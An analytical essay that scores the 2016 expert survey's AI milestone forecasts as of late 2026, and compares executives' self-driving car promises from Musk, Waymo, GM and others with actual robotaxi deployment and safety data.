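Levermore rounded the forecasts down to calculate the score. The survey recorded only three points for each task, usually none of them at five and a half years, so he used the last point that had passed. The essay task, with a 10% chance after two years and a 50% chance after seven, counted as a 10% forecast, although a straight line between the two points gives 38%. He warned that this made the researchers look more cautious than they were and unfairly worsened their score. It did make them look more cautious, since the rounded chances add up to only 6.8 milestones, while straight lines give 9.2. But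 the score hardly changes with straight lines, which give 0.22, because rounding down helped on tasks that had not happened, such as Angry Birds, about as much as it hurt on those that had.

The verdicts on individual milestones affect the score more than rounding does. Another copy of the post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), gives a score of 0.19. The scores differ because Levermore changed one verdict, on whether AI could explain its moves in computer games, from false to true after a reader objected.

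Two of Levermore's other verdicts were just as open to dispute. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same list and agreed with Levermore on every milestone except the school essay, which he counted as met in 2023. The other disputed milestone was to beat professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. In March 2020 DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard test. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, thought it more likely than not that this met the milestone, but three years later Levermore marked it as not met.

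The Atari verdict depends on which players and which games count, and Grace considered both. The testers had only about two hours of practice on each game, and some scores posted online were higher than theirs, but the survey question was about testers, not champions. "All Atari games" could mean the 57 in the test or the hundreds that exist. Researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from a list of 123 suitable games, so a program that can play all 57 can probably play most of the others. Grace concluded that a well-funded laboratory could cover the rest within a year, which is enough to meet the survey's "feasible" standard.

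If both the essay and Atari count as met, the researchers' score rises to 0.26, slightly worse than predicting 50% every time. The good 2023 result therefore depended on two judgments that other careful graders would have reversed.

### The 32 milestones in December 2026

The ten-year forecasts reached their deadline in the middle of 2026. The median forecast was exactly ten years for fifteen of the 32 milestones and less than ten years for another thirteen. The other half of the respondents estimated the chance of reaching a milestone within ten years, and those estimates, too, can now be scored, which was not possible in 2023.

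In the table, "probably" means the evidence is good but does not quite match the milestone's wording. "Unproven" means the public evidence is too weak to count the milestone as met, although a determined laboratory might be able to meet it. The one-year grace period runs until mid-2027, so some of these verdicts could still change.

| Field | Milestone | Median years to a 50% chance | Median chance within 10 years | Feb 2023 | Dec 2026 |
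|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Translate a newly discovered language using one bilingual text | 20 | 20% | No | Unproven |
| Language | Translate speech in a new language after learning it from subtitled films | 10 | 30% | No | Probably |
| Language | Translate as well as a bilingual person with no training in translation | 7 | 50% | No | Yes |
| Language | Handle telephone banking as well as human staff | 6 | 40% | No | Unproven |
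| Language | Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 10 | 65% | Yes | Yes |
| Language | Read a text aloud so that an expert takes it for a voice actor | 10 | 50% | No | Probably |
| Vision | Group pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes | 4.5 | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Vision | Recognise an object after seeing one labelled picture | 8 | 25% | No | Probably |
| Vision | Turn a video of a scene into one from a very different angle | 10 | 50% | Yes | Yes |
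| Maths, code and science | Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 35 | 5% | No | Yes |
| Maths, code and science | Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 50 | 5% | No | Yes |
| Maths, code and science | Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 5 | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Maths, code and science | Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 10 | 50% | Yes | Yes |
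| Maths, code and science | Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 10 | 20% | No | Probably |
| Answers and writing | Answer simple factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 5 | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Answers and writing | Do the same for open-ended factual questions | 10 | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Answers and writing | Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 10 | 40% | Yes | Yes |
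| Answers and writing | Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 7 | 25% | No | Yes |
| Answers and writing | Explain a machine's moves in any computer game it plays well | 10 | 30% | Yes | Yes |
| Answers and writing | Write fiction good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 30 | 1% | No | Unproven |
| Music | Compose and produce a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 10 | 27.5% | No | Probably |
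| Music | Produce a song that passes for a new one by a particular artist | 10 | 60% | No | Probably |
| Games | Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3 | 70% | Yes | Yes |
| Games | Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, from video of the screen | 5 | 70% | No | Unproven |
| Games | Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 4 | 90% | No | Unproven |
| Games | Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10 | 50% | No | Probably |
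| Games | Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 5 | 40% | No | Unproven |
| Games | Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | 8.5 | 10% | No | Unproven |
| Games | Match a novice at a random computer game after 10 minutes of play | 10 | 25% | No | Unproven |
| Robots | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 5.5 | 55% | No | Unproven |
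| Robots | Assemble any LEGO set from the instructions | 10 | 57.5% | No | Unproven |
| Robots | Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets on two legs | 10 | 30% | No | Yes |

This gives 15 milestones that AI has met, 7 that it has probably met and 10 that are unproven.

AI has clearly met some of the milestones since 2023. The translation milestone requires only the standard of a bilingual person with no training in translation, in widely spoken languages, and current chatbots reach it. They also write good school essays. The essay milestone required passing plagiarism detectors, which look for copied text, and a newly written essay contains none.

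The "probably" verdicts are less secure. In 2022 Google added 24 languages to its translation service without training it on any translated examples in those languages, which suggests that a laboratory could teach a system a language from films subtitled in that language. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Nadine Lavan and colleagues, 2025) found that listeners took 58% of cloned voices for human, compared with 62% of real ones. But those listeners were ordinary people, and the milestone requires an expert listener. AI agents that write and run their own code could experiment with a ball in a simulated world and fit equations to its motion, but their training data already includes Newton's laws, so success would be weak evidence that they had discovered anything.

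Whether AI can make a song good enough for the Top 40 depends on what "good enough" means. "Walk My Walk", a song by the AI-generated act Breaking Rust, topped *Billboard*'s chart of country downloads in November 2025, but that took only a few thousand sales, and the chart is much smaller than the Top 40. The same month, the streaming company Deezer reported that 97% of people in a survey of 9,000 could not tell which of a few tracks AI had made. AI songs are therefore probably good enough in quality, though hits also need fame and marketing. The best-known imitation of particular artists is "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song with cloned voices of Drake and The Weeknd that many listeners found convincing. However, a person wrote it, and the milestone requires AI to produce the whole song.

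In telephone banking, a capable AI system can still fall far short of a reliable service. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts made after it introduced an AI voice system, because the system had not reduced the work as expected. A leading laboratory might have built a better system, but the survey's milestone requires one that annoys customers no more than human staff do, which can only be tested with real customers.

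### Mathematics came decades early

The respondents' largest errors were in mathematics. One question asked about the Putnam competition, an annual exam for undergraduates in North America. The median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of matching the best entrants within 15 years and a 50% chance within 35. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the best human score was 90. The release came nine and a half years after the survey, a timing ratio of 0.27.

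Respondents thought the theorem milestone was even further off, giving it a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 50. It required a system that could "routinely and autonomously" come up with and prove theorems fit for top journals. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to many hard problems. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) describes it in *The Mathocalypse*, along with OpenAI's proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

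On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. He released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem requiring an insight whose timing nobody could predict. If October 2026 counts as the date of the theorem milestone, the timing ratio is about 0.2.

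A strict grader could still object to "autonomously". Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, although Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Humans had also stated the most famous of these problems long before. But in November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In this case the AI produced a new statement as well as its proof. With results like these coming weeks apart, it is hard to argue that no leading laboratory could build a system that meets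 the definition within a year.

The respondents seem to have judged mathematics by how hard it is for people. Very few people can do well in the Putnam, and far fewer can publish in a top journal, so they gave both tasks late dates. But mathematics suits machine learning because a program can often check an answer or a proof. Laboratories could therefore take language models already trained on a great deal of mathematics and train them further on huge numbers of problems, rewarding correct solutions. Folding a shirt is easy for most people, but a robot has to learn it with real cloth or in an imperfect simulation.

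### Robots and games

The respondents expected robots to fold laundry long before AI could do hard mathematics. They gave a 50% chance that robots would fold laundry as fast as a shop employee within five and a half years. Several companies have since shown robots folding clothes, but speed has remained a problem. In 2025 the start-up Dyna Robotics reported that its robot had folded napkins for 24 hours with a success rate above 99%, at about 60% of human speed. Napkins are also much easier to fold than shirts. If the milestone is still unmet, its timing ratio is at least 1.9.

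Assembling "any LEGO set" has been harder. Robots have put together small models, but the milestone also covers LEGO's Eiffel Tower, which has 10,001 pieces. The median respondent in one half of the sample estimated that the milestone would take ten years, and the other half gave it a 57.5% chance within that time.

The forecast for running, by contrast, was close to right. In April 2025, the fastest robot in Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoids took 2 hours and 40 minutes. A year later, a robot made by the Chinese phone company Honor won the race in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, several minutes faster than the human world record. At that pace it would run 5 km in just under 12 minutes, compared with the men's road record of 12 minutes and 49 seconds. It has not raced the fastest human runners over exactly 5 km, but the margin is large enough to count the milestone as met. The median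 forecast was ten years, so the timing ratio is almost exactly 1.

The difference between running and the other two tasks is probably that folding and assembly depend on skilled use of the hands. A running robot repeats a similar movement thousands of times on a fairly predictable surface, while a robot that folds or assembles has to handle soft or tiny objects that are never in quite the same position.

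In games, lack of effort explains some of the apparent failures. The respondents were most confident about Angry Birds, giving AI a 90% chance of success within six or ten years, depending on how the question was asked. Alexander noted in 2023 that AI had still not succeeded. Since then the leading laboratories have concentrated on language models and agents, and they would gain little from succeeding at Angry Birds. One of them could quite possibly have done it within a year at any time since 2020, in which case the forecast was correct but can't be shown to be.

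StarCraft is a similar case. In 2019 AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked players, but it did not reliably beat the best, and it received lists of units from the game rather than video of the screen. Grace wrote in 2020 that the milestone seemed close but had not been met as stated. DeepMind then moved on to other work.

The two milestones about learning quickly are harder to excuse this way, because many researchers have worked on making programs learn from less experience. EfficientZero, a program from 2021, matched or beat the human tester on about half of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play. The Atari milestone allows only 20 minutes, but it compares the program with a novice, which is a lower standard.

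### The score after ten years

The sum of the median chances for "within 10 years" is the number of milestones that the respondents expected AI to meet in that time. The table below compares this with the number that AI has met or probably met.

| Field | Milestones | Expected within 10 years | Met or probably met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 6 | 2.6 | 4 |
| Vision | 3 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Maths, code and science | 5 | 1.3 | 5 |
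| Answers and writing | 6 | 2.0 | 5 |
| Music | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Games | 7 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Robots | 3 | 1.4 | 1 |
| All | 32 | 12.9 | 22 |

The respondents were too pessimistic about everything except games and robotics, where they were too optimistic. Levermore saw the start of this pattern in 2023, when progress in text and code was ahead of the forecasts and progress in games and robotics was behind.

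The forecasts looked fairly good after five and a half years, but with these verdicts the Brier score for the ten-year chances is 0.34, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. The two mathematics milestones and Angry Birds account for about a quarter of the total error, but the score without them is still 0.29.

The other form of the question, which asked respondents for three dates, can also be scored. Linear interpolation between the dates gives the chance at ten years, or 90% if the 90% date had already passed. The next table shows both scores and how they depend on the doubtful verdicts. Its last row assumes that a laboratory could have met the milestones for StarCraft, Angry Birds, Go and 20-minute Atari if it had tried.

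| Treatment of the doubtful verdicts | Milestones met | Score from the chances within 10 years | Score from the years to a given chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the list of milestones | 22 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| "Probably" counts as unmet | 15 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Four unproven games also count as met | 26 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Only one of the six scores is better than 0.25, and it depends on the assumption about games.

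The respondents also failed to pick out which milestones would come first. Grace and colleagues combined both forms of the question by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. In the combined forecast, 20 of the 32 milestones were more likely than not to be met within ten years. AI has met or probably met 14 of those 20 (70%) and 8 of the 12 expected later (67%). Answers to the second form of the question show the same pattern, as respondents gave an average chance of 40% to the milestones that came true and 41% to those that remain unproven.

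If the respondents had given every task their average chance of 40%, their ten-year forecasts would have scored 0.30 instead of 0.34, where lower is better. Their judgments about which tasks were more likely to be achieved therefore made the forecasts slightly worse.

### Two forms of the question, two sets of answers

The two forms of the question cover the same information, so the answers should have matched, but they often didn't. Respondents who gave dates put a 50% chance on AI writing a Top 40 song within ten years, while those who gave probabilities put only 27.5% on it. For telephone banking, the figures were 90% and 40%.

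AI Impacts concluded that people consistently expect later dates when the question fixes the year and asks for the chance. Levermore checked ten milestones, found the effect in only five, and doubted that it was consistent. Across all 32 milestones, the effect is common but not universal. Fixing the year gave a lower chance at ten years for 22 milestones, the same chance for 6 and a higher one for 4.

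The wording of the question also changes what the survey appears to have predicted. Respondents asked for dates expected about 18 milestones to be met by mid-2026, while those asked for probabilities expected about 13. Twenty-two were met or probably met, so the first group was much closer on the total. Its score was only slightly better, though, because it was also more confident about the laundry, telephone banking and game milestones.

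Different people answered each form, so sampling error adds to the difference. Grace notes that only 19 and 20 people answered the two versions of the Atari question, so some disagreement is expected, but she calls the regular pattern across many questions "highly suspicious". The pattern suggests that many respondents had no settled view of when a task would become feasible and gave an answer that seemed reasonable for the question they were asked.

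### Alexander's argument from the 2022 survey

Alexander was at first impressed by the 2016 forecasts. By his count, six milestones had come earlier than the median date and six later, and the researchers had predicted the essay milestone to the year. He changed his mind after looking at the repeat survey that Grace's team ran between June and August 2022. It used the same questions and had about 740 respondents, 45 of whom had also taken part in 2016.

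The 2022 respondents did badly even on things that AI had already done. The poker program Pluribus had beaten leading professionals in 2019, but the respondents' median date for the poker milestone was 2027. Their median date for writing simple Python code and for grouping unfamiliar images was 2025, although Alexander dated both to 2021. These questions could have misled respondents, because few people expect a survey to ask when something will happen if it already has. ChatGPT was a fairer test because it came out about three months after the survey closed. The judges whom Alexander cites ruled that it met five more milestones, which the respondents had put between four and ten years away.

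Alexander suggests that the respondents were choosing numbers that sounded reasonable. In both surveys they put easy-sounding tasks a few years away, medium ones five to ten years away and hard ones much further off. If people give the same number of years whenever they are asked, they will look prescient in whichever year that number is right. He compares this to Platt's Law, the joke that human-level AI is always about 30 years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the respondents' dates would have moved six years later if they had followed the law exactly, and stayed the same if they had been predicting a fixed date. The median movement was three years.

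Later results from the same team support part of this. Grace and colleagues compared 18 of the tasks with the 2016 forecasts and found that 15 had moved later by 2022 and 2023 and only 3 had moved earlier, even though AI was advancing quickly in that period. The lack of any link between the expected and actual order of the 2016 milestones also fits the argument. Alexander found a similarly weak correlation, about 0.1 to 0.2, for the 2022 forecasts.

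But the explanation fits mathematics badly, because a group that always gave the same number of years could not have moved its median for the Putnam from 2051 to 2027, or its median for publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037. Alexander treats these two changes and the one for the bestselling novel as outliers that distort the average, so he prefers the median change. The two mathematics changes are also the clearest evidence that respondents had learned something, because they were very large and in the right direction. The new date for the Putnam was only about a year and a half too late.

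The correction for theorems was still far too small. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks. One was solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis or another Millennium Prize problem, without further help from humans. Respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do 33 of the tasks within ten years. The six they expected to take longer included proving publishable theorems and solving the long-standing problem.

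## Executives' dates for self-driving cars

The researchers who answered the 2016 survey had little to gain from any particular date. In the same years, the heads of car and technology companies gave customers, investors and reporters dates for driverless cars, and their companies stood to gain if people believed them. Most of these dates are easy to score because they concern deployment, so one can check whether members of the public could ride in the cars by then.

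Many of the promises refer to a scale from SAE International, an engineers' association. At level 2 the car steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road. A level 4 car needs no human driver within a limited area or in certain conditions, and a level 5 car needs none anywhere.

The table lists twelve promises in date order. In the last column, "at least" means the promise is still unmet or has come true only in a weaker form.

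| Date and place | Promise | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015, TED talk | Chris Urmson, head of Google's self-driving car project, says his 11-year-old son can get a driving licence in four and a half years, and "my team and I are committed to making sure that doesn't happen" | September 2019 | Missed. Waymo, as the project is now called, first let under-18s ride alone in July 2025, in Phoenix | At least 2.3 |
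| December 2015, to reporters | The Chinese internet company Baidu will put self-driving vehicles on the road in three years and mass-produce them in five | December 2018 for the first part | Missed for cars. Baidu began charging for driverless taxi rides in August 2022 | 2.2 |
| December 2015, *Fortune* interview | Elon Musk expects Tesla to have "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | December 2017 | Missed. Tesla had unsupervised taxis in Austin by August 2026 | At least 5.3 |
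| January 2016, press release | Renault-Nissan will launch cars that cross city junctions without the driver intervening | 2020 | Missed. A Nissan sold in China since 2025 can do it, but the driver must supervise | At least 1.9 |
| August 2016, press release | Ford intends to have a "high-volume, fully autonomous" level 4 vehicle in a commercial ride service | 2021 | Missed. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo, in 2022 | At least 1.9 |
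| September 2016, essay | John Zimmer, president of the ride company Lyft, says self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | September 2021 | Missed. Lyft sold its self-driving division five months before the deadline | At least 2.0 |
| October 2016, conference call | Musk says a Tesla will drive from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | End of 2017 | Missed. A Tesla owner reported a supervised coast-to-coast drive in December 2025 | At least 7.7 |
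| May 2017, report | The think tank RethinkX says shared self-driving electric cars will cover 95% of US passenger miles within ten years of regulatory approval | 2030 | Still open | – |
| November 2017, investor event | General Motors (GM) will be ready to run robotaxis (driverless taxis) on a large scale in big cities | 2019 | Missed. Its subsidiary Cruise started a small paid service in June 2022, and GM closed it in December 2024 | At least 2.2 |
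| March 2018, announcement | Waymo will launch a self-driving ride service for the public | End of 2018 | Late. The service opened that December with safety drivers at the wheel, and without them in October 2020 | 3.3 |
| March 2018, announcement | Waymo will add up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | Missed. Waymo gives roughly 80,000 to 130,000 rides a day | At least 1.8 |
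| April 2019, investor event | Musk says Tesla will have "over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | Missed. Tesla has about 1,300 | At least 4.5 |

Eleven of the deadlines have passed, and nobody met any of them. Musk's three promises have the highest ratios, partly because he set such short deadlines. His 2015 promise came true in a weak form, almost nine years late. Ford's promise is five years overdue and may never come true.

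A lenient grader could soften a few of these verdicts. In July 2018 Baidu announced that a partner had built 100 self-driving minibuses, mostly for parks and other closed sites, which arguably put self-driving vehicles "on the road" in time. The Tesla owner David Moss reported that his car drove itself from Los Angeles to South Carolina, but he sat at the wheel throughout and plugged in the charger by hand, which Musk had promised would also be automatic. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) describes signs that the taxis were working without supervisors in one city, but Musk had told *Fortune* that complete autonomy would work in a huge number of environments.

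Urmson was stating a commitment rather than a forecast. He was more careful a year later, at the South by Southwest festival in March 2016, when he said that estimates ranged from three to thirty years and that the truth was "a bit of both". He expected the cars to come first to places with good weather and easy roads, and much later to the rest. Waymo's start in the suburbs of Phoenix fits this prediction well.

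RethinkX's deadline has not passed, but its forecast is far from being met. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo drove 50.7 million driverless miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, Waymo covers about 0.006% of the roughly 3.3 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year. RethinkX based its forecast on how quickly people had switched to earlier technologies once they became cheaper, and on its expectation that a shared driverless car in 2021 would be four to ten times cheaper per mile than buying a new car. Driverless rides have not become that cheap. In spring 2025, the price-comparison company Obi found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber.

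### Brooks's list of industry dates

This table could give a false picture of the industry, because famous failures are easy to find. Rodney Brooks had a broader list of companies' dates for level 4 or 5 cars before he made his own predictions in January 2018. It covers carmakers, suppliers such as Continental and Nvidia, and ride companies such as Uber. Brooks (2023) reported that no company had met any date that had passed, and by his reckoning none had delivered late either. Brooks (2024) counted 17 dates that had passed, all of them missed, and six still to come. Some of the companies had withdrawn or postponed their dates in the meantime.

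Brooks doesn't count a car as driverless if people help it remotely, so another grader might change some of his verdicts from "never" to "late". Few, if any, of the predictions would then have come true on time. A bigger weakness is that he used the list to illustrate hype, and it could not include companies that refused to name a year. Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, for instance, said at the CES trade show in January 2017 that nobody in the industry was close to level 5.

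The 17 misses are also far from independent. The companies used similar sensors and methods, hired engineers from one another and watched their rivals' announcements, so one shared mistake about how hard driving is to automate could have produced all of them.

### Musk's record across 43 predictions

Greenberg and M. examined one executive, Musk, more thoroughly. They searched his posts for words such as "predict", "forecast" and "will", searched Google for interviews and news stories, and asked an AI research tool for as many of his predictions as it could find, whether true or false. They checked each result by hand. They left out trivial predictions and any that Musk could easily make true himself, such as that Tesla would make an announcement on a certain day. They published a preliminary version and asked readers for predictions they had missed, which changed the results very little.

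Of the 43 predictions, 7 came true on time: 2 of the 17 about Tesla and cars (12%), 2 of the 10 about the rocket company SpaceX, 2 of the 6 about society in general and 1 of the 10 about other subjects.

Greenberg and M. accept that other people would judge some cases differently and that they probably didn't find every prediction. Journalists may also write more about Musk's failures than his successes, especially in recent years, which would make the successes harder to find. But to bring him up to 50% correct, they would have to have missed 29 correct predictions and no wrong ones.

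Musk says that he aims for dates with a 50% chance of being met. If the 43 predictions had been independent and each had a 50% chance, the probability of seven or fewer coming true would be about 1 in 220,000. For two or fewer out of 17, it would be about 1 in 850. These probabilities are too low, because many of the predictions repeat the same mistake. Brooks notes, for example, that Musk has said every year since 2014 that full self-driving would arrive that year. Even so, it is hard to believe that the dates had an even chance of being met.

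His wording at the time also suggested a probability well above 50%. He felt "very confident" about robotaxis in 2020 and said that the million robotaxis would come "next year for sure". In 2014 he had been "confident" that hands-free motorway driving was less than a year away. Tesla took about four years, until October 2018, to release software that could drive from on-ramp to exit, and drivers still had to keep their hands on the wheel.

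### What the dates rested on

Several of the dates were internal targets that companies announced in public. Ford described its date as an "intent", Urmson described his as a commitment, and Musk described the coast-to-coast drive as a "goal". A target can be useful inside a company even if the engineers will probably miss it. Companies usually set such targets by assuming that each stage of the work will go to plan, and they leave no time for unforeseen problems.

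Demonstrations made the targets look realistic. In October 2016, when Musk promised the coast-to-coast drive, Tesla released a video of a car driving itself through Californian suburbs, with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, a senior Tesla engineer, testified in 2022 that Tesla had mapped the route in advance, that drivers had taken over during test runs, and that one car had hit a fence while trying to park. He said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build, not what customers could buy. Even an accurate video of one good drive would have shown little about how often the car failed.

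The best evidence for the executives' dates came from test driving. California requires companies to report how often a test driver takes over from the software for safety reasons or because of a fault. Waymo's rate fell from 0.8 takeovers per thousand miles in 2015 to 0.2 in 2016. GM also relied on extrapolation when it said it would be ready in 2019 if progress continued at the current rate.

A rate of 0.2 takeovers per thousand miles means one every 5,000 miles. In the four cities where Waymo has driven most, human drivers have a police-recorded crash about once every 250,000 miles. Waymo's test drivers were therefore taking over about fifty times for every such crash a human driver would have had. Many of those situations would not have ended in a crash without the takeover, but the gap between Waymo's cars and human drivers was still large.

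### Why rare situations defeated the dates

The remaining failures were also the hardest to fix. Suppose a road situation arises once in a million miles. Waymo drove about 636,000 miles in California in 2016, so the chance that its cars never met it that year was e^(−0.636), or about 53%. Engineers can't easily prepare for something they have never seen. And if there are a thousand such situations, a car meets one every thousand miles on average. When engineers fix the common problems first, the takeover rate falls quickly, then more slowly because each further fix prevents fewer failures.

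Proving that a car is safe takes even longer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If p is the chance of a death in each mile, the required number of miles n satisfies

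(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

According to Lambert, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the middle of 2026, so it has only now covered about that distance. When executives made most of the promises in the table, no company had driven even 1% of it without someone at the wheel.

Urmson knew about rare situations when he gave his TED talk. He showed the audience a scene one of Google's cars had encountered, in which a woman in an electric wheelchair was chasing a duck in circles on the road. The car slowed down and waited. Caution works in many strange situations, which is one reason Waymo could launch a service before its cars had encountered every kind of situation.

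In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian after another vehicle hit her and threw her into its path. The Cruise car then tried to pull over, as it would after an ordinary collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit, partly because of a dispute about whether the company had withheld video of the dragging. According to Brooks, the chief executive then resigned, GM cut Cruise's budget, and the company laid off 900 of its 3,800 staff.

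A rare event can also affect a whole fleet at once. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) quotes Waymo's explanation that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm, and that so many requests arrived at once that the replies came late. Stationary Waymos blocked junctions, and the company suspended its service in the area. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the problem was less their driving than the number of people available to help.

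### How far commercial motive explains the dates

A driverless taxi company doesn't have to pay drivers, which Brooks considers the whole point of the technology. Companies that seemed close to running such a service could attract investors and engineers. GM gave its 2019 date to investors, and six months later SoftBank agreed to put $2.25 billion into Cruise. Two days after Musk promised a million robotaxis, Tesla reported a quarterly loss of $702 million, and within two weeks it was raising over $2 billion. Tesla had also been charging car buyers for the promised technology since 2016, through an option called "Full Self-Driving" that cost $15,000 by January 2023.

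So executives had good reasons to choose early dates, and they faced few consequences for being wrong. But the companies also spent heavily on the technology, which they probably would not have done if the dates had been only advertising. According to Brooks, Ford and Volkswagen spent $3.6 billion on Argo, and GM put $8.2 billion into Cruise between 2017 and 2023, on top of the purchase price. Fear of being left behind may explain some of this spending, but a company with that fear must think its rivals could succeed.

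People with nothing to sell made similar mistakes. Bayesian Investor, for example, gave a 60% chance of affordable self-driving cars by 2023. Commercial motive probably explains why Musk's dates were so much earlier than other people's and why he kept repeating them. Misleading evidence from demonstrations and early mileage seems a better explanation than commercial motive for why so many others expected driverless cars around 2020.

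### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo now has the largest driverless service in the United States. Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) counts 14 cities with the service after openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, while The Last Driver License Holder's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas. In some places, only people who had signed up could ride at first. Waymo announced on 14 October, in *From the road* (2026), that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could now use the app.

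The most reliable ride figures come from California, where companies must report them. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives 1.53 million rides for September, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier. Waymo doesn't publish its fleet sizes, and an outside estimate of 4 million trips a month nationwide looks high. California had about 56% of Waymo's driverless miles in the second quarter, so the national total was then about 2.5 million rides a month if rides per mile were similar elsewhere.

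People still help the cars remotely. Hubbard reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California between July and September, about 4 for every 100 rides or one every 200 miles. In 2023, according to a *New York Times* report that Brooks cites, Cruise's staff had stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Cruise's chief executive said its cars often requested help early and then resolved the problem before anyone looked. Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their Californian miles without a passenger, which adds to the cost of each ride.

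Tesla is growing fast from a much smaller base. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* puts its fleet at just over 1,300 vehicles in early December, mostly in Texas and Florida. In the best week Lambert reports, in October, Tesla drove 558,000 miles with no safety monitor on board. Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the spring. Amazon's Zoox also carries passengers, on a smaller scale than Waymo.

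In China, Baidu's Apollo Go is the service closest to Waymo in size. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a report on Baidu's latest results, says that Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October and driven about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter. Those cities include some outside mainland China, such as London and Hong Kong, where Apollo Go is still testing its cars. Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Pony.ai and WeRide run smaller driverless services in several large Chinese cities.

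The safety evidence for Waymo is good. Comparisons had been difficult because driverless companies must report even tiny bumps, while many minor crashes between human drivers never reach the police. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used Waymo's crash reports to select only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. The resulting rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

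ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The data end in 2024, before Waymo offered the public freeway rides. 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026) reports that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) relays Waymo's own figure, which covers all 271 million miles. None of these results covers Tesla, whose cars use cameras without the laser sensors that Waymo's carry.

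### Right direction, five to ten years late

Defenders of the executives can say that they were right about the technology's direction and wrong only about the date, by perhaps five to ten years. That range somewhat overstates the delay for a basic taxi service with no driver. Waymo opened its service to the public less than two years after its deadline, Cruise began charging for rides two and a half years after GM's deadline, and Baidu was less than four years late.

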